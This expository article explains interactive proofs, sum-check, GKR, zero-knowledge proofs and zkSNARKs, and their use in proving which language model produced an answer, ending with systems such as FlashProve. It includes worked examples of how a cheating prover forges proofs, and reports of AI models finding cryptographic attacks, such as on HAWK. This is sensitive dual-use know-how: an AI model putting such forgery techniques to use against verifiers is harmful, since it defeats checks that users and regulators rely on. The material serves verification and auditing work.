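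For each layer $i$, counting down from the outputs, there is exactly one polynomial $W_i$ that has degree at most 1 in each variable and gives a gate's value when its variables spell out the gate's number in binary. In a layer of eight gates, $W_i$ has three variables, and $W_i(1, 0, 1)$ is the value of gate 5. One equation connects neighbouring layers:

$$W_i(z) = \sum_{b,c} \Big[\mathrm{add}_i(z,b,c)\big(W_{i+1}(b) + W_{i+1}(c)\big) + \mathrm{mult}_i(z,b,c)\,W_{i+1}(b)\,W_{i+1}(c)\Big]$$

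Here $b$ and $c$ run over all the gates in the layer below. The polynomial $\mathrm{add}_i$ equals 1 if gate $z$ adds the values of gates $b$ and $c$, and 0 for any other combination. The polynomial $\mathrm{mult}_i$ does the same for multiplication. For any gate $z$, all but one of the terms are therefore zero. The right-hand side is a sum over variables that each take the values 0 and 1, so sum-check applies to it.

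The prover first states the outputs. The verifier picks a random point $z$, evaluates the polynomial for the claimed outputs there, and asks the prover to show that $W_0(z)$ has that value. Sum-check reduces this to a claim about $W_1$ at two random points, and a further random challenge merges the two into a claim about one point. The prover and verifier repeat this for each layer until they reach the inputs, whose polynomial the verifier can evaluate on its own.

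The random points in GKR come from the whole field, not just from 0s and 1s, and changing one gate alters $W_i$ at almost all of them. Thaler warns against the common misreading that the verifier picks a random gate in each layer and checks it, which would nearly always miss a single changed gate among millions.

By Thaler's formulas, a circuit with 100 layers of 8 million gates takes about 4,600 rounds of sum-check, and the prover sends roughly 16,000 numbers, or a quarter of a megabyte. The original prover was slow, but later versions need time proportional to the size of the circuit. Walfish and Blumberg, in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, put the overhead of the best early system at 10 to 100 times the plain computation, and only for computations with a very regular structure.

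The verifier has to evaluate $\mathrm{add}_i$ and $\mathrm{mult}_i$ at random points, which it can do quickly if the wiring follows a regular pattern. Irregular wiring may require a long preparation, which the verifier can reuse for other inputs. The number of messages grows with the number of layers, so the protocol suits wide, shallow computations better than long chains of dependent steps.

Neural networks suit these methods fairly well because their layers repeat the same operations many times. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that many systems for verifying neural networks build on sum-check or GKR. Comparisons, such as checking whether a number is greater than zero, fit less well because they are not additions or multiplications. Proofs for transformers, the networks behind today's language models, need extra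 techniques for such steps.

The weights are a bigger problem because they are among the inputs to the circuit. A verifier of the largest Llama 3.1 model would have to read all 405 billion of them, and a company that keeps its weights secret would not let a verifier read them. The cryptography standards group ZKProof (2020) notes that sum-check alone hides nothing and does not keep proofs short when the prover relies on a lot of private data. Combining it with commitments solves both problems. The prover commits to the polynomial for the weights beforehand and later proves its value at the one point the verifier needs.

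### What two famous theorems promise

Sum-check also led to the theorem IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir completed in 1992. The theorem is that two classes of yes-or-no problems are identical. IP contains the problems for which a verifier with a feasible amount of time can check a "yes" through an interactive proof. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a feasible amount of memory, however long it takes. An amount is feasible here if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length.

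When the first player can force a win in a board game that always ends within a feasible number of moves, a sufficiently powerful prover could convince a verifier of this in a conversation of manageable length. A written proof would apparently need a reply to every possible line of play, which could fill more pages than anyone could read. Proposals to have AI systems debate each other before a human judge draw on the same class of problems.

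The theorem does not guarantee that such a prover can exist. In the standard protocol for counting the solutions of a logical formula with $N$ yes-or-no variables, the prover's work grows in proportion to $2^N$, so 100 variables require more than $10^{30}$ steps. Before the protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (GKR), even the protocols for easy problems needed an infeasible amount of prover time. They subtitled their paper "Interactive Proofs for Muggles", after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books, because earlier work had treated the prover as a wizard. The theorem also covers only problems with an exact mathematical definition, so it does not apply to the question of whether a model is safe to release until somebody defines safety as a calculation.

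The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, also from the early 1990s, shows that anyone with an ordinary written proof can rewrite it in a longer, redundant form. A verifier can then check it by reading a handful of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. Walfish and Blumberg explain that, with later refinements, three bits are enough. A false proof can pass about half of such checks, so a cautious verifier repeats them and reads a few hundred bits.

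A 1991 paper that helped lead to the theorem predicted that "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers". For decades this was possible only in theory. Walfish and Blumberg write that using the theorem directly would have taken thousands of years and more bits of storage than there are atoms in the universe. Later systems became practical by using better encodings, and Walfish and Blumberg say the speedups often reached a factor of a trillion.

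The theorem also assumes that the proof stays fixed while the verifier reads it. A prover that could choose each bit after learning which one the verifier wanted could easily cheat. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the verifier must either hold the whole proof or have some guarantee that the prover can't change it. In 1992 Joe Kilian provided this guarantee by having the prover commit to the encoded proof with a Merkle tree before the verifier chooses which bits to read. Soundness then depends on hash collisions being hard to find, so it holds only against provers with limited computing power. Cryptographers call such a protocol an argument instead of a proof.

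### When the prover can predict the questions

Suppose the verifier in the sum-check example uses 5 as its first challenge in every session, and the prover again claims that the sum is 10. The prover needs a first message whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 10, and whose value at 5 is the true value, 36. The line $63X + 24$ meets both conditions, since $24 + 87 = 111$, which is 10 modulo 101, and $63 \times 5 + 24 = 339$, which is 36. The remaining claim is then true, so the prover can answer honestly from there, and the verifier always accepts the false sum, even if its second challenge is random.

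Freivalds' test fails in the same way. A prover who knows that $r$ will be (2, 3) can replace the bottom row (43, 50) with (46, 48), since both give 236. Honest provers still pass, so completeness is unaffected, and the verifier has no sign that dishonest provers can now pass too.

A larger field does not make up for weak randomness. If the verifier's random number generator has only 1,000 possible starting states, a prover can prepare for one of them and succeed with probability at least 1 in 1,000, even if the field has $2^{128}$ elements. Thaler notes that if the verifier uses no randomness, interaction is pointless, because the prover can work out every question in advance and send the whole transcript as an ordinary written proof.

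Reusing a challenge is risky too, even when the verifier keeps it secret. An earlier system called Slalom saved work by preparing a secret challenge for each weight matrix and using it many times. Merbaum and colleagues object that repeated queries leak information about the secret.

Challenges don't always have to be secret. In sum-check, the verifier can make each challenge public once the prover has sent the message being tested. In the protocol about squares, though, the verifier must hide its coin flip until the prover has said how it landed.

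This dependence on surprise also limits who an interactive proof can convince. If an auditor runs sum-check with a company and sends the recording to a regulator, the regulator can't tell whether the challenges were random or the auditor gave them to the company in advance. The regulator must either trust the auditor or help choose the challenges. The usual way to avoid both is for the prover to compute each challenge by hashing the statement and everything it has sent so far. The proof then needs no interaction, and anyone can check it.

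## Zero-knowledge and succinct proofs

An interactive proof protects the verifier from false claims, but it may expose the prover's secrets. In sum-check, for example, every message contains partial sums of the prover's data. A company that keeps its model's weights secret needs a proof that convinces an auditor that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Goldwasser and colleagues defined this property, called zero knowledge, in the same paper that introduced interactive proofs.

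### The simulator

By their definition, a proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier, knowing only that the statement is true, could have produced everything it sees in the conversation by itself in a feasible amount of time. A program that produces imitation conversations in this way is called a simulator. If nobody can tell its transcripts from real ones, a real conversation can't help the verifier compute anything it couldn't compute before.

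In the protocol where the verifier sends $z^2$ or $yz^2$ and the prover says which, a verifier that follows the rules already knows the answer because it tossed the coin, so it could write the whole transcript itself. But a cheating verifier could send 42 instead and learn from the reply whether 42 is a square modulo $N$, which it may have no feasible way of working out itself. The definition of zero-knowledge requires a simulator for cheating verifiers too, so this protocol may not be zero-knowledge. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a longer zero-knowledge version, in which the verifier must first show that it formed its number by the rules.

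They also distinguished three strengths of the guarantee by imagining a judge who tries to tell real transcripts from simulated ones. In perfect zero knowledge, the two have exactly the same distribution, so the judge can only guess. In statistical zero knowledge, a judge with unlimited computing time but a limited number of transcripts does barely better than guessing. Computational zero knowledge holds only against a judge with limited computing time, so someone could record a proof today and extract the secret decades later.

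### Schnorr's protocol

Claus Schnorr's 1989 protocol is a small example that is still widely used. The prover has a secret exponent $w$ and has published $h = g^w \bmod p$. With $p = 23$ and $g = 2$, the powers of $g$ repeat every 11 steps, so arithmetic on exponents is modulo 11. If $w = 8$, then $h = 3$.

1. The prover picks a random $r$, say 5, and sends $a = 2^5 \bmod 23 = 9$.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge $e$ between 0 and 10, say 4.
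3. The prover sends $z = r + ew = 5 + 32 = 37$, which is 4 modulo 11.
4. The verifier checks that $g^z$ equals $a h^e$ modulo 23. Here $2^4$ is 16, and $9 \times 3^4 = 729$ also leaves remainder 16.

The random $r$ masks the secret, since it makes $z$ equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10.

A cheating prover who doesn't know $w$ can prepare for one challenge. If it expects $e = 3$, it can choose $z = 6$ first and then calculate the matching $a = 16$. It fails on any other challenge, so its chance of success is 1 in 11. With the numbers used in practice, the chance is about 1 in $2^{256}$.

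The simulator uses the same trick, picking $e$ and $z$ at random and computing $a$ last. Its transcripts have exactly the same distribution as real ones. The live protocol convinces the verifier only because the prover has to send $a$ before learning $e$.

This simulator works for an honest verifier, but a cheating verifier could choose $e$ after seeing $a$. If $e$ is a single bit, the simulator can guess it and retry if wrong, as MIT's course notes *Privacy and zero-knowledge proofs* (2023) explain. A 256-bit challenge is too long to guess. Damgård (2010) says in *On Σ-protocols* that it is therefore unknown whether a malicious verifier could learn $w$ from many runs of the full-size protocol.

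### Existence and knowledge

Schnorr's protocol shows that the prover knows the secret exponent. In this example, anyone can already check that the exponent exists without finding it, because $3^{11}$ leaves remainder 1 modulo 23, which means that 3 is a power of 2 modulo 23.

Knowledge is hard to define for a machine, which might store a secret in scrambled form or spread it through its program. Damgård uses a definition by Bellare and Goldreich that does not depend on how the secret is stored. Under this definition, a prover knows a secret if an efficient procedure, called an extractor, can compute the secret by running the prover, which it may rewind to an earlier point. In the example, the extractor sends the challenge 4 and gets the answer 4. It then rewinds to just after the prover sent $a = 9$, sends the challenge 6 and gets the answer 9. The answers differ by 5 and the challenges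 by 2, so $2w = 5$ modulo 11, and $w = 8$.

A real verifier can't rewind the prover, so it can't do this. But if the prover uses the same $r$ in two sessions, anyone who sees both transcripts can recover $w$ by the same subtraction.

The distinction is essential for claims about AI models. Suppose a company has published the hash $c$ of its model's weights and wants to prove that the model scores 95% on a test. There are far more possible sets of weights than hash values, so some weights with hash $c$ almost certainly score 95%, whatever the company's own model scores. Proving that such weights exist would be worthless. The company must instead prove that it knows such weights, which is informative because it could know a second set with the same hash only if it had found a collision.

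Damgård also shows how to prove knowledge of one of two secrets without revealing which. The prover runs the protocol honestly for the secret it knows and uses the simulator for the other. The verifier sends one random string, and the two challenges must combine into that string, so the prover can choose only one of them in advance. A company could use such a proof to show that an answer came from one of two approved models without saying which.

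Soon after the first zero-knowledge proofs, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed that, under a common assumption, any statement has a zero-knowledge proof if a computer could efficiently check an ordinary proof of it. This includes the statement that a program run on secret data gives a certain output.

### From a program to equations

A zkSNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a zero-knowledge proof that consists of a single short message and is quick to check. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) describes the usual construction, which begins by turning a program into equations over a finite field.

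Consider a toy network with secret weights $u_1$, $u_2$ and $v$, public inputs 3 and 5, and arithmetic modulo 101. It computes $3u_1 + 5u_2$, squares the result to get $t$, and multiplies $t$ by $v$. The prover claims to know weights for which the output is 80. Written as equations, the claim is

$$(3u_1 + 5u_2)(3u_1 + 5u_2) = t, \qquad v \cdot t = 80.$$

The weights 2, 1 and 4 satisfy them, since $11^2 = 121$ is 20 modulo 101 and $4 \times 20 = 80$. The secret values, including the intermediate result $t$, are called the witness.

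For comparisons and other steps that don't fit this form, the prover can show that each input appears with its output in a precomputed table. If the proof concerns weights with a published hash, the equations must also cover the calculation of that hash. One run of SHA-256's compression function takes tens of thousands of equations, so cryptographers have designed hash functions, such as Poseidon, that need only a few hundred.

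Each equation has an error, its left side minus its right, which should be zero. Showing that the errors add up to zero is not enough, because errors of 1 and −1 would cancel. The verifier therefore chooses a random multiplier for each error. With multipliers of 7 and 12, the same two errors add up to $7 - 12 = -5$. The prover can then use sum-check to show that the multiplied errors add up to zero, after which the verifier needs only the value of the witness polynomial at a random point.

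### Polynomial commitments

The witness polynomial is long and secret, so the prover uses a polynomial commitment to prove that the value is correct. There are two main ways to build such a commitment.

The pairing-based method, which Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg published in 2010, uses polynomial division. Let $f(X) = X^2 + X + 2$, so $f(3) = 14$. Then $f(X) - 14$ divides exactly by $X - 3$, and the quotient is $q(X) = X + 4$. If the prover falsely claims that $f(3) = 15$, dividing $f(X) - 15$ by $X - 3$ leaves a remainder. The prover can therefore support a claimed value by committing to the quotient $q$.

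To keep the proof short, the verifier checks the equation $f(s) - 14 = (s - 3)\,q(s)$ at a single point $s$ that nobody knows. A setup procedure picks $s$, publishes $g, g^s, g^{s^2}$ and so on, and destroys $s$. The prover uses the published values to calculate its commitment, $g^{f(s)}$, and its proof, $g^{q(s)}$. The verifier then uses a pairing, an operation on certain elliptic curves that allows one multiplication of hidden exponents, which is enough to check the equation. The commitment and the proof each take less than 100 bytes, even for a polynomial with millions of terms.

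Anyone who kept $s$ could forge proofs of false values. Suppose $s = 10$ in the toy field of 101 elements, so $f(s) = 11$. They could forge a proof that $f(3) = 15$ using 86, the number that gives $11 - 15$ when multiplied by $s - 3 = 7$.

Hash-based methods need no secret setup. The prover evaluates its polynomial at several times as many points as are needed to determine it, and commits to the resulting table with a Merkle tree. The verifier opens some randomly chosen entries to test that the table is close to one that a polynomial of the right degree would produce. This uses only hashes, but the proof is much larger because it contains many openings.

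The prover makes either kind of proof zero-knowledge by adding random terms to its polynomials, so that the few values it reveals look random. In Schnorr's protocol, $r$ masks $w$ in much the same way.

### Fiat–Shamir

The last step removes the live verifier. The prover instead gets each challenge by hashing the transcript, an idea Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986. In Schnorr's protocol, $e$ becomes a hash of $h$ and $a$. The prover still can't predict $e$ before fixing $a$, and a cheating verifier can no longer choose $e$. Adding a text to the hashed data turns the proof into a digital signature on that text.

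The hash has to cover every earlier message. If a programmer leaves one out, the prover can choose that message after seeing the challenge. A cheating prover can also retry in private. A one-in-a-million chance of success is small in a live conversation, but a computer can hash a million variations of a first message in about a second. Designers therefore usually aim for 128-bit security, which means a cheating prover would need about $2^{128}$ attempts to forge a proof.

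*On the Fiat–Shamir Security of Succinct Arguments from Functional Commitments* (Chiesa, Guan and colleagues, 2025) proves that combining polynomial-style commitments with Fiat–Shamir is sound for a broad family of systems, including the widely used Plonk. The proof treats the hash as a truly random function.

### Three costs

A zkSNARK's efficiency has three separate measures: the size of the proof, the time to check it and the time to produce it. Checking a proof usually takes far less time than producing it.

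| | Pairing-based | Hash-based |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Usually needs a secret that someone must destroy | Public, no secret |
| Typical proof size | Hundreds of bytes to a few kilobytes | Tens to hundreds of kilobytes |
| Typical checking time | Milliseconds | Milliseconds to tens of milliseconds |
| Large quantum computer | Could forge proofs | No known efficient attack |

Quantum computers threaten pairing-based proofs because a known quantum algorithm finds secret exponents efficiently. The best known quantum attacks on a good hash function only reduce its security somewhat, and a longer hash makes up for the loss.

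Proving time has fallen fastest. Developers of the Ethereum blockchain want proofs that let its computers check a block of transactions without rerunning them. Kadianakis (2025) reports in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* that the time to prove a block fell from 16 minutes to 16 seconds within nine months, while the cost fell 45-fold. The Ethereum Foundation then set a goal of 128 bits of provable security and proofs of at most 300 kilobytes by the end of 2026. Kadianakis notes that these goals conflict, because more security typically means larger proofs.

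One way to shrink a hash-based proof is to wrap it in a pairing-based proof that the original passes verification. The resulting proof is tiny, but it brings back the trusted setup and the vulnerability to quantum computers. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) ruled out wrappers that need a trusted setup.

### What the verifier still trusts

Every zkSNARK depends on some problem being hard. Pairing-based systems depend on the difficulty of finding exponents on elliptic curves and of related problems. Hash-based systems depend on collisions being hard to find, and many have also relied on an unproven conjecture about error-correcting codes.

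The conjecture determines how many table entries the verifier must open. Suppose the table is four times as long as necessary. Mathematicians have proved that the test works when a false table differs from every valid one in up to about half of its entries. Each opening then misses the fraud with probability 1/2, so the verifier needs 128 openings for 128 bits of security. Many developers assumed that the test also works when up to nearly three quarters of the entries differ. Each opening would then miss the fraud with probability 1/4, and 64 openings would be enough.

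In November 2025 several papers, including Crites and Stewart's *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, disproved the most optimistic versions of this assumption. Fenzi and Sanso (2025) noted that several deployed systems operated in the optimistic range. According to Mohnblatt's *Proximity Gaps* (2025), returning to proven settings doubles the proof size and checking time but hardly changes the proving time. Moving only to the nearest settings that nobody has refuted adds 2–3%.

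Kadianakis warned that a system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have only 80, which would make forgery about a million times easier. The full 128-bit guarantee still depended on conjectures in August 2026. In *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026), the Ethereum Foundation invited people to use AI agents to try to raise the proven security level, with the proof checker Lean testing every submission.

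If a proof system needs a secret setup, the verifier has to trust that somebody destroyed the secret. Developers usually spread this trust by having many people each contribute a random number, so that the combined secret stays unknown if at least one of them deletes theirs. Ethereum ran a setup like this for a different purpose, with more than 140,000 contributions. With that many, it is quite safe to assume that at least one person deleted their number, though a later verifier still can't check this.

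### When the hash fails as a source of randomness

The verifier also trusts a fixed, public hash function to replace random questions. In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that Fiat–Shamir can fail for a standard kind of protocol, whichever hash function it uses. Fenzi's *How to prove more false statements* (2026) extended this result to systems that generate the statement from a program, including variants of two well-known systems.

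Experts disagree about how serious this is. Bruce Schneier, in his blog post *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the affected situations "still highly contrived" and expects no practical break. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, consider the result alarming because blockchains use the affected kind of proof system. The known failures require the cheater to influence the computation being proved. An auditor can therefore reduce the risk by specifying the program, which is easier for one agreed model than for a blockchain that runs anybody's code.

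Arnon and Yogev propose another defence, which is to make the challenge take a lot of work to derive. The prover must solve a puzzle that takes more work than the whole computation being proved, and include the solution in the hash. Checking a solution is quick, so the verifier's work barely grows. Their security proof covers only three-message protocols in an idealised setting, and they don't rule out new kinds of attack. They call the alternative of banning programs that can compute the hash function highly impractical, because hash functions are deliberately simple and proof systems have to handle large computations.

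Fenzi's simpler repair is to derive the first challenge from the final equations instead of from the program that generated them. He proved that this restores the soundness the system has when its statements aren't generated from a program. Guan and Yogev (2025), in *Micali's SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir*, built a hash-based system that is sound without any idealised hash. Their system needs strong assumptions and is a demonstration of feasibility, but it shows that no single attack can defeat every system of this type.

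### Bugs

Ordinary programming errors have undermined deployed proofs more than this theoretical problem has. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, describe a critical bug that their AI auditor found in a library of OpenVM, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. The library accepted a value from the prover without checking it properly, so a malicious prover could pass off false equations as true. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* reported a flaw in the checking software of a similar system, SP1. The developers fixed both flaws.

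Zero knowledge can also hide whether anyone has exploited a bug in a proof system. The cryptocurrency Zcash, which uses zero-knowledge proofs to keep payments secret, had a flaw for four years that would have let someone create coins from nothing. Antipov (2026), in *Zcash четыре года скрывал дыру*, reports that nobody can establish whether anyone did. Similarly, an AI regulator that discovered a bug in a proof system might have no way to tell which past proofs were false, unless the companies had kept the data and could prove everything again. Formally verified checkers, whose code comes with a mathematical proof of correctness, would remove some of these bugs.

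### AI attacks and long-lived proofs

A history of failed attacks can be weaker evidence of security than it looks, as Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) shows. HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. The AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher guiding it was not an expert in that branch of cryptography.

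The attack exploits a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK and effectively halves its key strength. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps to recover a key fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended security, which removed much of HAWK's appeal. Wetmore (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that the designers withdrew the scheme, and takes this as a sign that the review process worked, since nobody had deployed it.

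HAWK is not part of any zkSNARK described here, and Anthropic's results affected no system in use. But the model also improved attacks on Poseidon, a hash function designed for proof systems, by less than a factor of ten. According to The Hacker News (2026), five models each broke 6 to 12 full-strength schemes on CryptanalysisBench, a test that academics and Anthropic built. Older and more heavily studied functions such as SHA-256 seem safer for records that must last decades, though they make proving slower.

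Suppose a regulator checks a proof in 2027 and somebody breaks the proof system in 2035. The regulator's conclusion still stands if nobody knew of the attack in 2027. But a proof filed without a reliable date would be worthless, because anyone could have forged it after the system was broken. A public log can supply the date, but it can't show that nobody had already found an attack and kept it secret. A price of $100,000 makes that possibility more realistic, and so does the time it takes to check an attack. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to confirm another attack, on a weakened version of the encryption standard AES, that the model had found in a week.

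A company that keeps its committed data can prove old claims again with a newer system, as long as the original commitment is still binding. The company should therefore also commit to the data under a new hash function before the old one fails. Secrecy cannot be renewed this way, but many pairing-based systems have perfect or statistical zero knowledge, so a quantum computer could forge new proofs without learning the secrets behind old ones.

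### What the proof is about

Even a flawless proof covers only its formal statement. Scaramuzza and colleagues illustrate zero knowledge with a citizen who proves that their income is below $30,000 without revealing it. The formal statement might be only that the citizen knows a number below 30,000, which is true of everyone. For the statement to be about income, it must include something like the tax office's signature on the number, and the verifier must then trust the tax office.

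A typical statement about an AI model is that the prover knows weights $W$ and a random value $r$ such that $H(W, r) = c$, and that running program $f$ with those weights on input $x$ gives $y$. The verifier has to establish separately that $c$ belongs to the model an auditor tested, that $x$ is the question the user asked, and that $f$ is the intended program. In many systems the verifier holds only a short verification key derived from the program, and a key supplied by the prover could belong to a different program. The proof does not show that $y$ is true or safe.

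## Proving which model produced an answer

Proof systems are currently better at verifying which model ran than at verifying anything else people want checked about an AI system. The verifier has a commitment $c$ to some weights, an input $x$ and an answer $y$, and wants evidence that the model with those weights outputs $y$ when given $x$. Researchers call this provable inference, where inference means running a trained model.

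For a language model, the claim also needs a rule for choosing tokens, because the network itself outputs only a score for each possible next token. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the highest-scoring one. Let $W$ be the weights behind $c$ and $f$ the public program that runs them. An answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ is then correct if, for every $i$,

$$y_i = \text{the highest-scoring token in } f_W(x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

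Read literally, this takes $n$ forward passes, but the prover needs only one. In a transformer, the scores at each position depend only on the text up to that position. Once the answer exists, the prover can feed it in with the prompt and get the scores for every position at once. Services already process prompts this way, in a stage called prefill. A single pass over the whole text also consists of large matrix products, where sum-check saves the verifier the most work.

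### Putting a transformer into equations

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and a step that processes each list on its own. Before proving anything, developers quantise the weights and intermediate values, which means rounding them to whole numbers on a fixed scale.

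The program also has to round during the computation. With a scale of 1,000, a weight of 0.372 becomes 372 and an input of 1.503 becomes 1,503. Their product, 559,116, is on a scale of a million, so the program divides by 1,000 and rounds down to 559. A finite field has no rounding operation, so the prover supplies the quotient 559 and the remainder 116. It proves that $559{,}116 = 1000 \times 559 + 116$ and that the remainder lies between 0 and 999. Without the limit on the remainder, the prover could claim a quotient of 2 and a remainder of 557,116.

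For the matrix products, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, use sum-check. Their system proves the scores of reward models, which grade other models' answers. Let $A$ hold the tokens' lists, $B$ the weights and $C$ their product. Then

$$\tilde C(u,v) = \sum_{k \in \{0,1\}^d} \tilde A(u,k)\,\tilde B(k,v).$$

The tildes mark polynomials that give a matrix's entries when their variables are set to the binary digits of the row and column, as $W_i$ did for gates in the GKR protocol. If each list has 4,096 numbers, $k$ has 12 binary digits and sum-check takes 12 rounds. The verifier picks $u$ and $v$ at random and is left with one claim about $\tilde A$ and one about $\tilde B$, each at a single point. The prover settles the claim about $\tilde B$, the polynomial for the weights, by opening the commitment to the weights. The previous step produced $A$, so the prover must next prove the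 claim about $\tilde A$, and so on back to the input.

Softmax and normalisation need lookup tables. Softmax turns attention scores into shares that add up to 1, by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. No short formula of additions and multiplications gives the exponential, so the prover takes its values from an agreed table. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables of 65,536 entries, and its exponential table covers inputs from −8 to 8. To prove a division, the prover supplies the result and shows that multiplying it by the divisor gives the original number. Normalisation, which keeps the numbers in each list at a steady size, uses a table of inverse square roots.

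The prover must then show that every value it looked up really is in the table. A common method uses fractions. Suppose the table contains 1, 2 and 3, and the prover used 2 twice and 3 once. Then

$$\frac{1}{X-2} + \frac{1}{X-2} + \frac{1}{X-3} = \frac{0}{X-1} + \frac{2}{X-2} + \frac{1}{X-3}.$$

The prover commits to the values and to the counts 0, 2 and 1, and the verifier tests the equation at a random $X$. If the prover had used 5, the left side would contain $1/(X-5)$, which no counts on the right could match. To look up an input $a$ together with its output $b$, the prover merges them into one number, $a + \gamma b$, where $\gamma$ is another random challenge. The prover can use the same method to show that a remainder is between 0 and 999.

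Wang proves each layer separately, so that several machines can work at once and each needs less memory. If the proofs weren't linked, a provider could invent an input for each layer and still produce valid proofs. Each proof therefore refers to commitments to the layer's input and output, and the verifier checks that each layer's output commitment matches the next layer's input commitment. The proofs for a 12-layer network total about 83 kilobytes.

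The proof applies to the rounded model. Wang's tables alone changed perplexity by less than 0.0001, but rounding a whole model can have a larger effect. Liao and colleagues found that rounded reward models agreed with the originals on which of two answers was better in 93.5% to 99% of cases.

### From GPT-2 to a model with 400 billion weights

Early systems were slow even for small models. Wang reports that the system ZKML took about an hour on ordinary processors at the scale of GPT-2, whose small version has 124 million weights. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026) reports that zkLLM (2024), which used a graphics processor (GPU), took about 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights.

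These times don't all measure the same task. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) criticize zkLLM for concentrating on particular components, such as softmax, and zkGPT (2025) for being a partial implementation that handles a single token. DeepProve covers every token of an answer. It proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3, and checking takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. It reached 1,855 tokens a minute with the work spread over several machines. It saves time by proving that the finished text is correct instead of encoding the token-by-token generation directly, which could have required a circuit that grows with the square of the text's length.

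Other groups moved to larger models. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a provable version of DeepSeek, with proofs of constant size and no trusted setup. Liao and colleagues took 50 to 206 seconds to prove a single score from a reward model with 1 to 8 billion weights. VerInf, an open-source system, then proved a forward pass through Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, but took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

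### FlashProve

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a zkSNARK system for the same model. Anthropic researchers built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the proof company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the problem as hidden substitution, either by a routing service trying to save money or by an attacker who tampers with the answers. FlashProve relies on hash functions, so no efficient quantum attack on it is known, and its designers aimed for 128-bit security.

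*17秒验明AI"真身"！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026) describes the system's two phases. In the first, the provider encodes the weights and commits to them, which takes about 39 minutes. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that one commitment covers about 16 million requests, and that each user downloads about 6.5 MB once. In the second phase, the provider records the matrix products, roundings and table lookups for each request, and proves that they followed the rules and used the committed weights. The proof hides the weights and intermediate values but not the model's architecture.

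Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain 128 sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks one of them for each token. Every token also passes through one shared expert. Only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion weights are active for any token, and FlashProve's work grows with the smaller number. The proof must also cover the router's choice, or the provider could run the wrong expert undetected. It doesn't reveal which expert ran.

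The weights take up about 232 GB, far more than the 80 GB of memory on the Nvidia H100 used in the tests, so FlashProve keeps them in the host computer's memory and loads them a section at a time. Proving a single 1,024-token request took about 58 seconds. Proving a batch of 24 such requests took 223 seconds, or about 9 seconds each, because the requests run concurrently and share the queries that test the weight commitment. The reported speed of about 110 tokens a second comes from this batch.

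| | VerInf | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Proving hardware | One DGX Spark, a desktop machine | One H100 and 24 processor cores |
| Task | 1,000 tokens | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens |
| Proving time | 14.3 hours | 223 seconds |
| Proof size | 93.6 GB | 18.78 MB per request |
| Checking time | 17.7 hours on 20 cores | 17 seconds per request on 24 threads |

FlashProve was more than 5,000 times as fast per token. Part of that difference comes from using an H100, which is much more powerful than a DGX Spark, and 孙 notes that the tasks also differed. FlashProve's proofs are also about 5,000 times smaller, which is not a result of faster hardware.

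Proving still takes far more computing than running the model. The researchers compared proving with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, on eight H100s. Per GPU, proving took about 72 times as long as vLLM's prefill for the same requests, and 94 times as long at the heaviest load. Generating text usually takes more GPU time per token than prefill, so the multiple is probably lower when compared with the total GPU time for a long answer.

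### What one proof covers

The speed of 110 tokens a second counts every token in the request, including the prompt. In the main test, each proof checked only the first output token. Checking every token of the reply did not take measurably longer, but counting only the reply's tokens gives a speed of about 39 a second. That figure is more useful to a customer who wants whole answers proved.

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, or roughly 750 English words, which is too little for most work with long documents or code. Attestable, a start-up that announced $20 million in seed funding in August 2026, lists a limit of 16,000 tokens for its proof system, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Attestable calls its speed measurements alpha results.

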